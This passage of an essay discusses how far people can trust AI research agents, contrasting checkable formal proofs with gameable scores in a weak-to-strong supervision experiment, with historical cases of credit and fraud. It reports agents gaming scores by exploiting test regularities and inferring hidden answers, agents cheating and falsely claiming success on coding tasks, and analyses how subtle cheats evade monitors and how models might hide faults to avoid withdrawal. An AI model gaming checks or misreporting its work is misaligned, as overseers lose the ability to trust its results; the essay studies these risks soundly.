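Suppose somebody had mistakenly written that for every packing and every r there is a number c that makes the inequality true. The wording is nearly the same, but it allows a different c for each container. Any container holds a finite number of centres, so the prover can always choose a c large enough. The statement therefore has a proof of a few lines, but it puts no limit on density. The checker would accept the proof, and an AI system searching for any proof that passes might find this one first.

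The formal statement of VP ≠ VNP needs the same care, because it has to define what counts as a calculation. If the definition did not let a calculation store a result and reuse it, the theorem would rule out fewer shortcuts than mathematicians intended. Reading definitions like these takes an expert, but it is far less work than reading the proof.

People must also look for assumptions that the prover has added. The formal Kepler proof had one. Part of the team used a different checker, Isabelle, to prove that their list of possible counterexamples was complete. Hales translated the statement of this result by hand and entered it in HOL Light as an unproved assumption. He calls this translation "the weakest link" in the project. If the translation had changed the meaning, the rest of the proof could have rested on a false assumption. Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on, and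 a reader of an AI proof should check that list.

Finally, someone has to make sure that the checker is sound and that nobody has tampered with it. Hales and colleagues thought HOL Light extremely unlikely to accept a false theorem unless a user deliberately hacked it. They could ignore that possibility because the users were mathematicians who wanted a true result. Developers have less reason to ignore it, because they have already caught research agents looking for ways around their tests. They can run the checker on a machine the agent can't reach and recheck the proof with a second program, as the Kepler team did when it exported the main part of its proof to HOL Zero.

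### Alignment results that are easy to check

Researchers have no formal definition of deception that covers what a model might say in ordinary conversation. So although a developer might like a theorem saying that its model never deceives users, nobody can state one for a checker to test.

Some alignment results are easier to check than to produce. Suppose an agent tries 50,000 prompts and finds one that makes a model lie about the contents of a file. A reviewer can run that prompt twenty times, compare the answers with the file and confirm the fault in a few minutes. The reviewer doesn't need to know how the agent searched or whether it reported the other 49,999 results honestly.

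If the agent reports that it found no such prompt, the reviewer has no comparable test to run. The agent may have searched badly, stopped early, or hidden what it found. A developer can therefore delegate the search for faults with fairly little trust, but needs much more trust to accept a report that a model has none. Developers usually need a report of that second kind before releasing a model.

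### The April 2026 experiment

Many other alignment problems have neither a proof nor a single decisive example, but researchers can score progress on some of them. In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which AI agents worked on one of these, weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than they are, and will sometimes give those systems wrong answers to learn from. Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model label the training examples for a stronger one. They want the strong model to learn the task without copying the weak model's mistakes.

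Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. In the main task, a model had to say which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (method − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "method" is the accuracy of the student trained on the teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the same student trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right on 60% of questions and the ceiling is 80%, a method that gets the student to 75% has a PGR of (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. PGR is negative when the method makes the student worse than its teacher.

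The PGR formula divides by the gap, so it is unreliable when the gap is small. One extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.05 to the PGR if the gap is 20 points, but 0.25 if it is 4 points. Wen and colleagues chose two models with a large gap between them.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. With the invented accuracies above, that improvement would raise the student's accuracy from 64.6% to 79.4%. The agents cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

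The two people and the agents did not put in equal effort. The people worked eight hours a day for a week, 112 hours in total, adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. But the researchers mainly wanted to know whether agents could make progress without close supervision, and the agents made a great deal of progress.

The agents could work this way because checking their results took so little effort. The researchers removed the correct answers from the agents' workspace and kept them on a separate server. An agent could submit its model's predictions as many times as it liked and get a score each time, without anyone having to read its method.

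### Gaming the score

The agents also raised their scores in ways unrelated to learning from a weak teacher. Some exploited regularities in the questions, some selected lucky training runs, and some used the scores to work out hidden answers. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to prevent such tricks, but none of them had predicted these. When the researchers blocked one method, the agents found others.

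The researchers found that limiting submissions suppressed the gaming only if the limit was as strict as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. They admit that with unlimited submissions their test set was no longer a proper test, because the agents could learn something about the answers from each score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that the researchers detected the gamed entries and disqualified them, which protects the result from the tricks they recognised.

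A better check was to test the methods on tasks the agents had not worked on. The researchers tried two successful methods on mathematics and coding problems. They let themselves adjust the settings but not change the methods.

| | Mathematics (PGR) | Coding (PGR) |
|---|---|---|
| Best idea | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second idea | 0.75 | worse than the weak teacher |

The best idea kept much of its advantage on coding, where its score of 0.47 was still twice that of the human-tuned methods. The second idea failed on coding because it relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much worse there than in mathematics. A developer who had seen only its score on the original task would have had no warning that it would fail.

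The researchers then tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems. The improvement was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's general account describes this idea as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that its PGR was 0.78, so the trial apparently did not test the method that reached 0.97. They suspect they used the idea poorly, because they tried only one simple way of asking the model for its preferences.

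The trial is therefore weak evidence either way, and a clear answer might have required a lot of data. Suppose two models are each right on about 75% of questions, and the developer tests them on separate random samples. To distinguish a true gain of half a percentage point from chance, the developer would need about 60,000 questions for each model. Test scores can confirm a large improvement, like the one in the small models, with relatively few questions, but a small improvement takes far more.

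### Why a score is weaker than a proof

If a sound checker accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, but a score can rise without any improvement in what it is meant to measure. For example, performance gap recovered (PGR) is supposed to measure how well a strong model learns from a weak teacher, but an agent that answers the test questions some other way gets the same credit.

The difference matters more as agents make more attempts. Suppose agents produce 1,000 attempted proofs, of which 10 are valid. The checker accepts those 10 and rejects the other 990, and the failures waste only computing time. Now suppose agents try 1,000 training methods, of which 10 really work and 20 only exploit the test, and all 30 get high scores. A developer who accepts high scores will be wrong two times out of three. With 10,000 attempts there would be ten times as many of both kinds, and an agent trying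 to get the highest score may well end up with one that only exploits the test.

A badly written formal statement has the same weakness as a score. Proving the mistaken version of the Kepler conjecture would show nothing about how balls pack. But the mathematicians can read the whole statement before anyone starts work, and it does not change. To find every loophole in a score, a developer would have to understand all the regularities in the test data and everything the agents can do with the scoring system. Wen and colleagues did not manage this even in a small experiment.

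People can partly make up for this by reading the methods. Wen and colleagues say that in their experiment, they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, because that reward wouldn't favor understandable methods. They suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow.

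Anthropic argues that evaluation could become the main bottleneck in alignment research, because agents can generate and test ideas so easily. It also says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, with one objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are less suited to it.

Even for weak-to-strong supervision, researchers can calculate PGR only in the small version of the problem, where people can already tell which chatbot answer is better or whether a program works. They need correct answers to score the student and correct labels to train the model that sets the ceiling. Developers won't have these for a future model that answers questions no person can judge, so they will have to choose a training method because it worked where they could check the answers. That method may not work on the new questions. The second idea in the April experiment worked on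 chat and mathematics but then failed on coding.

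## Credit, responsibility and what the worker stood to lose

Readers who can't check a result themselves often ask who signed it. The signer gets credit for the result, and readers know whom to question if something looks wrong. Medical journals treat both credit and responsibility as part of authorship, but historically one person often did the work while another took the credit or answered for it.

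### What a name is for

Maskelyne's observing books recorded who had timed each star. Kinnebrook lost his job because of this record, but two centuries later it also let historians compare his timings with Maskelyne's. If the books had left out the observers' names, his late timings would have looked like unexplained scatter that nobody could correct.

The almanac's ledgers were less accurate about Mary Edwards, whose tables went to Greenwich as her husband's work until he died. Maskelyne's corrections still went to the couple's house, so the mistake probably did the almanac no harm. But her husband got the credit for her years of good work, and she might have lost her income when he died if Maskelyne had not learned that she had been doing the calculations.

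The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules medical journals use to decide such questions, tries to keep credit and responsibility together. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions, and an author must meet all of them:

- a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data;
- drafting the text or revising its important content;
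- approving the final version;
- agreeing to be accountable for all of it, which means making sure that somebody investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Authors should also be able to say which colleague is responsible for which part. Anyone who meets the first condition should get the chance to meet the others, so an employer like Boyle could not leave an assistant like Papin off the title page by never showing him the proofs.

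People who meet only some of the conditions for authorship go in the acknowledgements, with a note of what they did. The ICMJE advises editors to require written permission from anyone acknowledged, because readers may assume that they endorse the paper's conclusions. A technician who is only thanked can therefore be held partly responsible for the paper.

Some workers prefer not to be named. In *Invisibility and Labour in the Human Sciences*, Bangham and Kaplan (2016) describe Caitlin Wylie's study of fossil preparation laboratories, where technicians use certain kinds of invisibility to keep power and autonomy. If nobody asks about a technician's methods, she can work as she thinks best, but the scientist who publishes research on the fossil then knows less about how she prepared it.

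### Marietta Blau's photographic plates

Marietta Blau, one of the three women Chadwick tested in Vienna, lost much of the credit for a method that made tests like his less necessary. A flash on a zinc sulphide screen vanished at once, so physicists had to rely on what the person counting reported. Blau recorded particles in a photographic emulsion, where each one left a track of dark grains that a second person could examine a year later.

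Pettersson suggested the problem, and Blau first detected protons this way in 1925 (Galison 1997, *Marietta Blau*). She worked at the Vienna institutes from 1923 to 1938, mostly without pay. Her brother recalled that when she asked about a lectureship, a professor told her that being both a woman and a Jew was too much.

Because Blau's name was on the method, critics knew whom to challenge. In 1935 the physicist H. J. Taylor measured 60 tracks of alpha particles that should all have been the same length, found a spread of 20%, and concluded that the method was unsuitable for measuring the energies of particles in detail. Blau and her former student Hertha Wambacher replied that the error came from a short stretch missing near the end of each track, and that Taylor had used particles with short tracks. A variation of 1 unit in the missing stretch is 20% of a track 5 units long but only 2%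 of a track 50 units long. Taylor qualified his objection the following year. The exchange improved understanding of the method, and it depended on Blau being there to answer.

In 1937 Blau and Wambacher left plates on a mountain near Innsbruck for five months. The plates recorded "stars", in which several tracks spread from the point where a cosmic ray had shattered an atomic nucleus. Germany took over Austria the next March, and Blau fled, while Wambacher, an ardent Nazi, stayed. Blau later told her friend Leopold Halpern that the Gestapo had seized her scientific notebooks as she left Germany, and that she believed the notebooks had ended up with her old colleagues. Galison says this may never be confirmed.

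In the 1940s Cecil Powell turned the method into a large enterprise at Bristol, where women called scanners, who searched the plates, worked with an international team of physicists and chemists. Powell won the Nobel Prize in 1950. Erwin Schrödinger had nominated Blau, without success, and Sime, in *Marietta Blau*, blames her exclusion on a flawed decision process, her forced emigration and the conduct of her Vienna colleagues. In the 1960s the film manufacturers Ilford and Kodak were each willing to contribute £100 a year to support her, but she declined.

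Blau's loss was first of all an injustice to her, but it also harmed physics. Galison points out that in exile she had no part in the network of people who made the film, tested it and compared interpretations of what they saw. She knew more than anyone about how the early plates could mislead, but she was teaching 24 hours a week in Mexico City, where few physicists would have thought to ask her.

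### Hardwig's argument about character

Blau could explain and defend her whole method, but in a large collaboration often nobody can do this for the whole result. The philosopher John Hardwig discussed the problem in two papers, *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) and *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991). One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or checked all the work behind it. His argument runs roughly as follows.

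1. Each author has direct evidence for only a small part of the result.
2. For the rest, an author's evidence is that a colleague says there is good evidence.
3. The colleague's word is worth something only if the colleague is competent, careful and honest, and knows the limits of their own competence.
4. Science of this kind therefore rests partly on the character of scientists, as well as on data and logic.

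Critics can accept the first three steps but dispute the fourth. They may agree that colleagues need to behave honestly, but reply that good character is only one possible reason to do so. A scientist caught inventing data can lose a career, so even a selfish scientist will report honestly if they expect fabrication to be caught.

How far this reply goes depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that a cheat is caught, L the loss if that happens, and g the gain if it does not. Cheating does not pay if

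p × L > (1 − p) × g

Dividing both sides by p shows how large the loss has to be.

| Chance of being caught | Cheating does not pay if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|
| 50% | the gain |
| 20% | 4 times the gain |
| 5% | 19 times the gain |
| 1% | 99 times the gain |

### Two frauds and the incentive condition

Maskelyne's surviving rates of pay let us estimate how large a loss would have deterred Keech and Robbins, the almanac computers who copied from each other. At the 1773 rate, a computer earned £6 5s for a month of tables. Suppose copying saved him half the work, worth about £3, and he thought he had a 5% chance of being caught. Dismissal would then have to cost him more than about £59 to deter him, or the pay for nine and a half months of tables.

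A computer who expected to work on the almanac for years seems to have had that much to lose, but a dismissed man could find other work. If that work paid four-fifths as much, losing the almanac cost him only £1 5s a month, and honesty left him better off only if he expected nearly four more years on the almanac. The money Maskelyne demanded from the two men added to their loss, though he may have rehired them later, which would have reduced it.

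Maskelyne could do more to deter cheating by raising the chance of detection. If that chance is 50%, a loss of just over £3 is enough. His comparer examined every pair of tables, and this probably kept more computers honest than the threat of dismissal did, provided they knew how closely he looked.

At Industrial Bio-Test, both quantities were too small for years. The FDA first became suspicious six years after the laboratory began its PCB studies, and the court convicted Paul Wright and his colleagues seven years after that. The laboratory kept its largest customer in the meantime, and someone who made up body weights in the early 1970s would have had little reason to expect a conviction a decade later.

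Philip Smith, the assistant, later testified about Wright's invented numbers, though he did not start the federal investigation. His testimony shows that delegates can check their principals, because they see how the work is done. But an assistant in Smith's position has poor incentives to speak up. He may lose his job if he reports his superior and nobody believes him, and even if they do, most of the benefit goes to strangers the chemicals might have harmed.

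Hardwig's argument is strongest here, because somebody has to report the fraud before p can rise, and that person often has a selfish reason to keep quiet.

The condition also assumes that people weigh the consequences of what they do. A careless worker who never thinks about being caught will not respond to a larger penalty. Whoever checks the work must also be honest, so a scientist who relies on incentives still relies on the character of the people who enforce them. Incentives can reduce how much trust science needs, especially where errors are easy to find, but they do not remove the need for it.

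### What an AI model has to lose

An AI research agent has no career, salary or reputation of its own. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that scientists can trust one another because they can hold one another responsible. They can rely on AI systems, as they rely on instruments, but they can't trust them in this sense. On this view, a developer needs much more evidence before accepting an agent's report than before accepting a colleague's.

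Developers can retrain their models, a power Maskelyne lacked over his computers. A fine works only if the worker fears it, but training can change a model's behaviour whether or not the model cares about the outcome. Much of this training rewards outputs that score well and penalises others, so the incentive condition applies almost literally, with g as the reward for a successful cheat and L as the penalty for a detected one. A developer can set L at 20 times g without needing a court to enforce it. With a 5% chance of detection, cheating then loses slightly more reward on average than it gains, so training should discourage it.

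But some cheats are easier to catch than others. Here are the average effects of that penalty on two kinds, in units of g.

| Kind of cheat | Chance of detection | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Crude | 10% | 0.90 − 2.00 = −1.10 |
| Subtle | 1% | 0.99 − 0.20 = +0.79 |

Training would discourage the crude cheat and encourage the subtle one. Raising the penalty to 100 times the gain would make both unprofitable, but it would also punish honest agents more harshly for the monitor's mistakes. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest work, an honest agent loses 1 unit on average, as much as a successful cheat gains. The agent may then learn to avoid anything that looks suspicious, including surprising results that are true.

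Withdrawing a model has a different weakness. The threat of withdrawal deters a model only if it affects the model's behaviour, and then it also gives the model a reason to hide any fault that would get it withdrawn, as Wright had a reason to hide the gaps in his data. Withdrawal is still useful without deterrence, since a withdrawn model cannot repeat the error.

Retraining or withdrawing an AI can therefore partly substitute for what a human worker stands to lose, mainly for errors the developer can detect. Both help least on tasks that are hard to supervise, where errors are rarely detected and a human colleague's honesty would also matter most.

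### Why journals do not accept AI authors

The ICMJE updated its rules in January 2026 and added a section on AI. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* tells authors not to list or cite an AI system as an author. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says this is because such tools "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". The people who submit a paper are responsible for everything in it. They must describe how they used AI, and journals may in some circumstances treat a failure to do so as misconduct.

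Under this rule, an AI that can't take responsibility for a paper can't be an author, however much it contributed. An agent might design a study, analyse the data and draft the paper, which would meet the first two conditions for authorship, and still fail the fourth. Its contribution then appears in the methods or the acknowledgements, and readers can tell from the author list who is responsible for the paper but not who had the ideas.

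Mathematicians have reached similar conclusions. One of the discipline's values listed in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, is that specific authors take credit for results and responsibility for their correctness. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo 2026) proposes giving mathematicians no credit for anything that standard AI tools could have done, even if they did it by hand. They would still get credit for other contributions, including choosing the problem, creating concepts and taking responsibility. Guo thus treats responsibility as a contribution that earns credit, whereas the ICMJE treats it as a condition for receiving any.

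Both approaches depend on authors saying truthfully what the AI did. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements, and begins with his own. He used a GPT model to find examples and legal precedents, recall words and help with the bibliography, and he wrote all the text himself. A reader who doubts one of the precedents therefore knows that the error might have come from the model.

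### Verifying, simplifying and clarifying

On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their method finds one in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. Computer scientists had wanted such a method for decades.

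Aaronson quotes the three as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They then carefully verified the work, and afterwards simplified and clarified it.

Readers of this paper know that three experts have gone through the argument but did not think of it. This is a modest claim to credit but a good basis for trust, because a proof contains everything needed to check it. The authors can answer for every step without knowing how the model found the proof.

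Other results have come out with nobody able to do that. When OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, Aaronson wrote that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the proofs. Some had formal versions that a computer could check, but others did not. A week earlier, an advisory group of mathematicians had published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), drawing on more than 600 replies to a survey. It keeps the traditional rule for papers that a mathematician fully understands. For the rest, it asks the company to:

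- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- supply a formal proof as far as possible;
- say how it chose the problems, and how many of similar difficulty the model tried and failed to solve;
- help pay for mathematicians to understand the results, without directing their work.

The company thereby takes on a duty to make understanding possible later, in place of an author's claim to understand the proof already.

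### Who answers for an alignment result

Suppose a safety team publishes a method that stops a model from deceiving users. An agent thought of the method, wrote the code and ran the tests, and the team verified, simplified and clarified the work. Khanna and his colleagues described their work in the same way, but "verified" means less here. Reading the code and rerunning the tests won't show the team which tests the agent decided not to run, or whether the model has merely got better at passing the tests the agent ran.

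The team can still meet the ICMJE's fourth condition, under which authors must make sure that questions are investigated but need not have checked everything personally. The team therefore has to preserve the prompts, logs, data and exact version of the agent that an investigator would need. Blau, for example, could not consult her notebooks after 1938. A developer who deletes an old model can no longer rerun it on the same files with one instruction changed, which would be better evidence than asking a newer model why the old one made a choice.

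Beyond listing names, a useful statement of responsibility would specify who checked the code, who chose the tests, which of the agents' conclusions nobody checked independently, and who decided that the evidence was good enough to release the model. Who made the release decision matters most, because people are responsible for that decision even if agents did all the research. The statement would also include how many methods the agents tried, for the same reason that the mathematicians want to know about failed problems.

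The incentive condition also applies to the company. It gains from a prompt release if nobody challenges a reassuring result, and it loses money and reputation if somebody shows the result was wrong. But much of the harm from a deceptive model would fall on other people, so the company's own loss may be far smaller than the total. Outsiders can make it more likely that a wrong result is detected only if they see enough of the evidence, and the public did not see enough of it in METR's review of Anthropic.

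Employees can also raise it, as Smith did at Industrial Bio-Test. When agents take over the work of assistants, fewer people see how the company produced a result and could testify about it. The agents' logs may contain the same information, but the company keeps them and decides who reads them.

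## Noticing the unexpected and judging the evidence as a whole

Principals have found noticing the unexpected and judging the evidence as a whole the hardest research tasks to delegate. A principal can check a delegate's answer only after asking the question. If an assistant sees something strange and ignores it, the report may be accurate, but the principal will still miss a discovery. Somebody also has to decide what all the results mean together, and comparing two sets of tables or running a proof checker does not settle that.

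### Half a centimetre of chart paper

In the mid-1960s Antony Hewish, a radio astronomer at Cambridge, designed a telescope to find quasars, which are compact and very distant radio sources. Compact sources seem to flicker as their waves pass through the gas streaming from the Sun. Hewish's research student Jocelyn Bell helped build the telescope, then ran it and analysed its output by herself. From July 1967 its pens covered 96 feet of chart paper a day.

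In *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?*, Bell Burnell (1979) says her team did not use a computer at first because they did not yet know how the telescope behaved. They also thought a person could recognise different kinds of signal, which would be difficult to program a computer to do. After a few hundred feet of chart, she could tell flickering sources from radio interference. Six or eight weeks into the survey, she noticed some "scruff" that looked like neither, and she remembered seeing it before, from the same patch of sky. In slides for a later talk, she said it took up about half a centimetre of the 120 metres of chart from each four-day scan.

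Bell relied heavily on her memory of the earlier charts. A scan contains 24,000 half-centimetre stretches. If a program had flagged 1% of the ordinary ones as odd, she would have had 240 false alarms to check every four days. But if false alarms fall at random, the expected number of places flagged on three scans in a row is only 24,000 × 0.01³, or about 0.02. So an oddity that looks trivial on one chart is worth pursuing when it comes back in the same place.

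For weeks Bell went out each day to make faster recordings and got nothing but receiver noise. The source reappeared on a day she skipped to attend a lecture. At the end of November she caught it and saw regular pulses 1⅓ seconds apart. Hewish first thought they must be man-made, a reaction Bell later called very sensible. He came to see for himself the next day, and they began to rule out explanations. The signal appeared about four minutes earlier each day, as the stars do, so it was unlikely to come from equipment on Earth. Two colleagues picked it up with another telescope, which ruled out a fault in the first. Just before Christmas Bell found a second source in a different part of the sky, with pulses 1.2 seconds apart. The sources were pulsars, the spinning remnants of collapsed stars.

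Hewish could not have told Bell to look for pulsars, because nobody knew they existed. He had given her the raw charts and enough time with them to learn what was normal. She also knew the equipment well enough to judge whether a strange trace came from a fault.

Jocelyn Bell had little to gain from the discovery in the short run. She was trying to finish a thesis on something else and falling behind on the chart analysis, and she went home "very cross" one evening that the signals had turned up on her telescope. The pulsars went into an appendix of the thesis. Her supervisor, Antony Hewish, later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery, but she did not. She defended this, arguing that a supervisor answers for a project's failures and should benefit from its successes. A research agent that a developer rewards only for finishing its assigned task has even less reason to investigate a small anomaly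 like the half-centimetre of "scruff" on Bell's chart.

### The ozone values that NASA flagged

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer over their Halley station had thinned sharply each spring. A NASA satellite had been measuring the same region since 1978. According to a popular story, NASA's software had thrown the low values away, and nobody there noticed until the British published. In *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017) admits that he had often told a version of this story before he looked into it.

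The software flagged the low values but did not delete them. It calculated total ozone by comparing the satellite's readings with 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, explain that the profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units, the usual measure of ozone. The software could not reliably process readings far outside that range, so it marked them as suspect. Schmidt gives the cut-off as 180 units.

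Because its computers were slow, NASA's team did not process the data for October 1983 until the middle of 1984. The number of flagged values over Antarctica had jumped. Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the data, write that the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. But in an oral-history interview that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, Farman says that the software was flagging something like 70% of the October data and nobody was looking. In December 1984, five months before the British paper appeared, the team submitted a conference abstract about the low values. This shows that they knew about the low values independently, but not how quickly they noticed them.

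The NASA team first suspected the instrument, since the satellite was well past its one-year design life. After ruling that out, they compared its values with readings from the ground station at the South Pole, which they trusted. The station reported normal ozone, about twice what the satellite showed, but its values were wrong because its staff had read the wrong channels on their instrument. The team had done what a careful principal should do with a surprising result, and the independent check misled them. In October 1984, the station sent them new data directly, which confirmed the satellite's low readings.

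The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi had presented low ozone readings from the Syowa station at a conference in 1984, but they attracted little notice. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether a satellite could confirm values of around 200 units at Halley. His letter went to a NASA centre that did not handle the satellite data, which nobody had yet processed. Gavin Schmidt concludes that poor communication between groups caused more of the delay than excessive faith in an algorithm did.

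Research agents discard data too, such as runs that crash and replies that a scoring program cannot read. Suppose an agent tests a model on 10,000 prompts, drops 150 unreadable replies, and finds deception in 30 of the other 9,850, a rate of 0.3%. If all 150 dropped replies were also deceptive, the true rate would be 1.8%. A developer can require agents to save and count the data they drop, and to report this worst case beside the main figure. If earlier versions of the model produced only 20 unreadable replies, the increase to 150 is itself a finding, and somebody should read the replies.

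The developer also has to bring scattered observations together. Bell had seen all the charts, whereas the evidence about ozone was spread over several groups that barely communicated. A developer with thousands of agents is more like the ozone researchers, because each new copy of an agent may see an anomaly once, dismiss it, and remember nothing. The developer could have every agent write unexplained results to a shared log and use software to count the ones that recur. Vaid found that agents tend to copy their teammates' cheats when they see them, so the agents should be able to add to the log but not read it.

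### Should people or machines look at the film?

Particle physicists argued openly about which parts of noticing the unexpected a machine could take over. During the late 1950s and 1960s, their bubble chambers produced thousands, then millions, of photographs, according to the historian Peter Galison in *Fortran, physics, and human nature* (1992). He returned to the dispute in his 1997 book *Image and Logic*.

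Luis Alvarez, who ran the largest American group, at Berkeley, gave machines the repetitive calculations and had people look at the pictures. *Author's Response* (Galison, 1999), a reply to reviewers, explains Alvarez's reasons. He wanted his staff to get through as many pictures an hour as possible. He also believed that machines would remain worse than people at recognising the unexpected, and that physicists had more to gain from finding unknown kinds of particle than from measuring the masses of known ones slightly better.

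Others put more effort into automation. Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, developed the flying spot digitizer, which measured tracks on film. Powell (not the Nobel laureate Cecil Powell), who started the project with a colleague in 1959, presented it as a way to make the analysis faster and more accurate, which are the right goals for someone who already knows which tracks to measure.

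People also missed things that were plainly visible on the film. *First neutral-current experiments* (Galison, 1983) reproduces a photograph from Gargamelle, a bubble chamber at CERN, in which a shower of particles starts from a single point. Physicists at first classified pictures like this as neutrons hitting nuclei, a familiar nuisance. They later understood that many of the pictures showed an invisible neutrino bouncing off a quark, an interaction nobody had yet established. The Gargamelle events fitted an existing category well enough that nobody had to think about them, unlike Bell's scruff, which bothered her because it matched neither of her categories.

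Alvarez's belief about machines is harder to defend now. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, agents found regularities in the test questions that none of the researchers had predicted, and many agents in Vaid's study could tell that a test was faulty. But some of those agents used what they noticed to raise their scores, so a developer has to ask both whether an agent can spot an oddity and whether it will report it.

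The developer can test whether an agent reports the unexpected by planting an oddity unrelated to its assigned task. For example, an agent might be asked to measure flattery in a model that switches to French whenever a prompt mentions a bridge. If the agent mentions the French in only 5 of 50 reports, it can't be relied on to report anomalies as Bell did. The developer also needs runs with nothing planted, to identify agents that list so many oddities in every report that readers would overlook the French. Even a good score may not carry over to oddities nobody has thought of, because the developer can't plant those.

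### Why the overall judgement is hard to supervise

Once people have noticed the evidence, someone has to decide whether it is good enough to act on. In AI development, the largest such decision is whether to release a new model. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents could lead a developer to get this decision badly wrong even if the agents are not trying to. The four researchers work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

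Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of agents does the research needed to judge the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming. A model is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden aim. They assume that the agents doing the research are not schemers themselves, but they worry that the assessment will look convincing and contain undetected errors.

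They start from how people check different tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear criterion of success, so experts agree on whether somebody has done it correctly. A fuzzy task has no such criterion, but it may still be easy to supervise. For example, people cannot fully specify what makes something look like a bus, yet they are almost always right about whether a photograph contains one. On a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, human judgement is systematically flawed. Asking more people does not help much, because they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

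According to Bowkis and colleagues, this last group includes deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety. Researchers cannot put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they measure substitutes, such as its honesty on a test, and then judge how much these show about its safety. Tasks that look well defined also involve such judgements. An agent looking for bad behaviour in a model has to choose which behaviours to look for, what test situations to build and how to describe an ambiguous result.

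Human researchers face the same difficulty, so Bowkis and colleagues need further reasons to think that AI makes it worse. They give several:

- Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they do not.
- Agents make mistakes that no colleague would make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is in a test. A human reviewer may not think to look for this.
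- Agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.
- Copies of a model share their training, so their errors are more alike than those of different people.
- An AI system may eventually offer arguments that no person can follow.

The first reason is the most important. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in every 1,000 claims, reviewers can spot 80 of them, and training on the reviewers' feedback removes nine-tenths of those 80 but none of the rest. The reviewers now see 8 errors instead of 80, so the agent looks ten times better. It actually still makes 28 errors, and the reviewers can't spot 20 of them.

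Bowkis and colleagues have little direct evidence that this has happened in alignment research. They report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But they acknowledge that the developers could count those failures only because they were easy to catch. The kind of error that worries Bowkis and colleagues would not appear in such figures.

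### No safe trial and error

Scientists have often judged evidence badly and recovered. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give it up. Physicists were wrong for decades, but their belief did no damage in that time. Bowkis and colleagues argue that an AI developer may not get the same chance to recover. If a dangerous model is wrongly assessed as safe, the developer may release it before anyone finds the mistake, and the harm may be impossible to undo.

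This overstates the contrast in one respect. Most failures of models in use are not catastrophic, and developers do learn from them. Developers can also release a new model to a few users first. But this feedback is weakest for scheming, the failure that matters most. A scheming model would behave well while people could still stop it, so months without an incident would be poor evidence about what it would do later.

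Developers could try to teach agents to judge such evidence well by training them on related tasks with known answers and hoping that the skill carries over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests before designing new ones. But if those tests do not measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict the wrong thing. Alternatively, developers could use AI to help people supervise. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue about a claim until a person only has to judge a single disputed step. Bowkis and colleagues think debate suits a chain of deductions, in which one bad step breaks the whole argument, but they know of no satisfactory version for evidence whose uncertainties are linked.

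### Ten papers that share an assumption

An assessment can be wrong even when every paper in it is sound, if the papers' uncertainties are linked. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of why AI models behave as they do, so an error in that theory could undermine all ten.

Suppose a developer starts with a 20% suspicion that the model is scheming, so the odds are 4 to 1 that it is safe. Each paper reports a favourable result, which a safe model would certainly produce and a scheming model would produce a third of the time. Each paper therefore makes "safe" three times likelier relative to "scheming". If the papers are independent, a scheming model would pass all ten with probability

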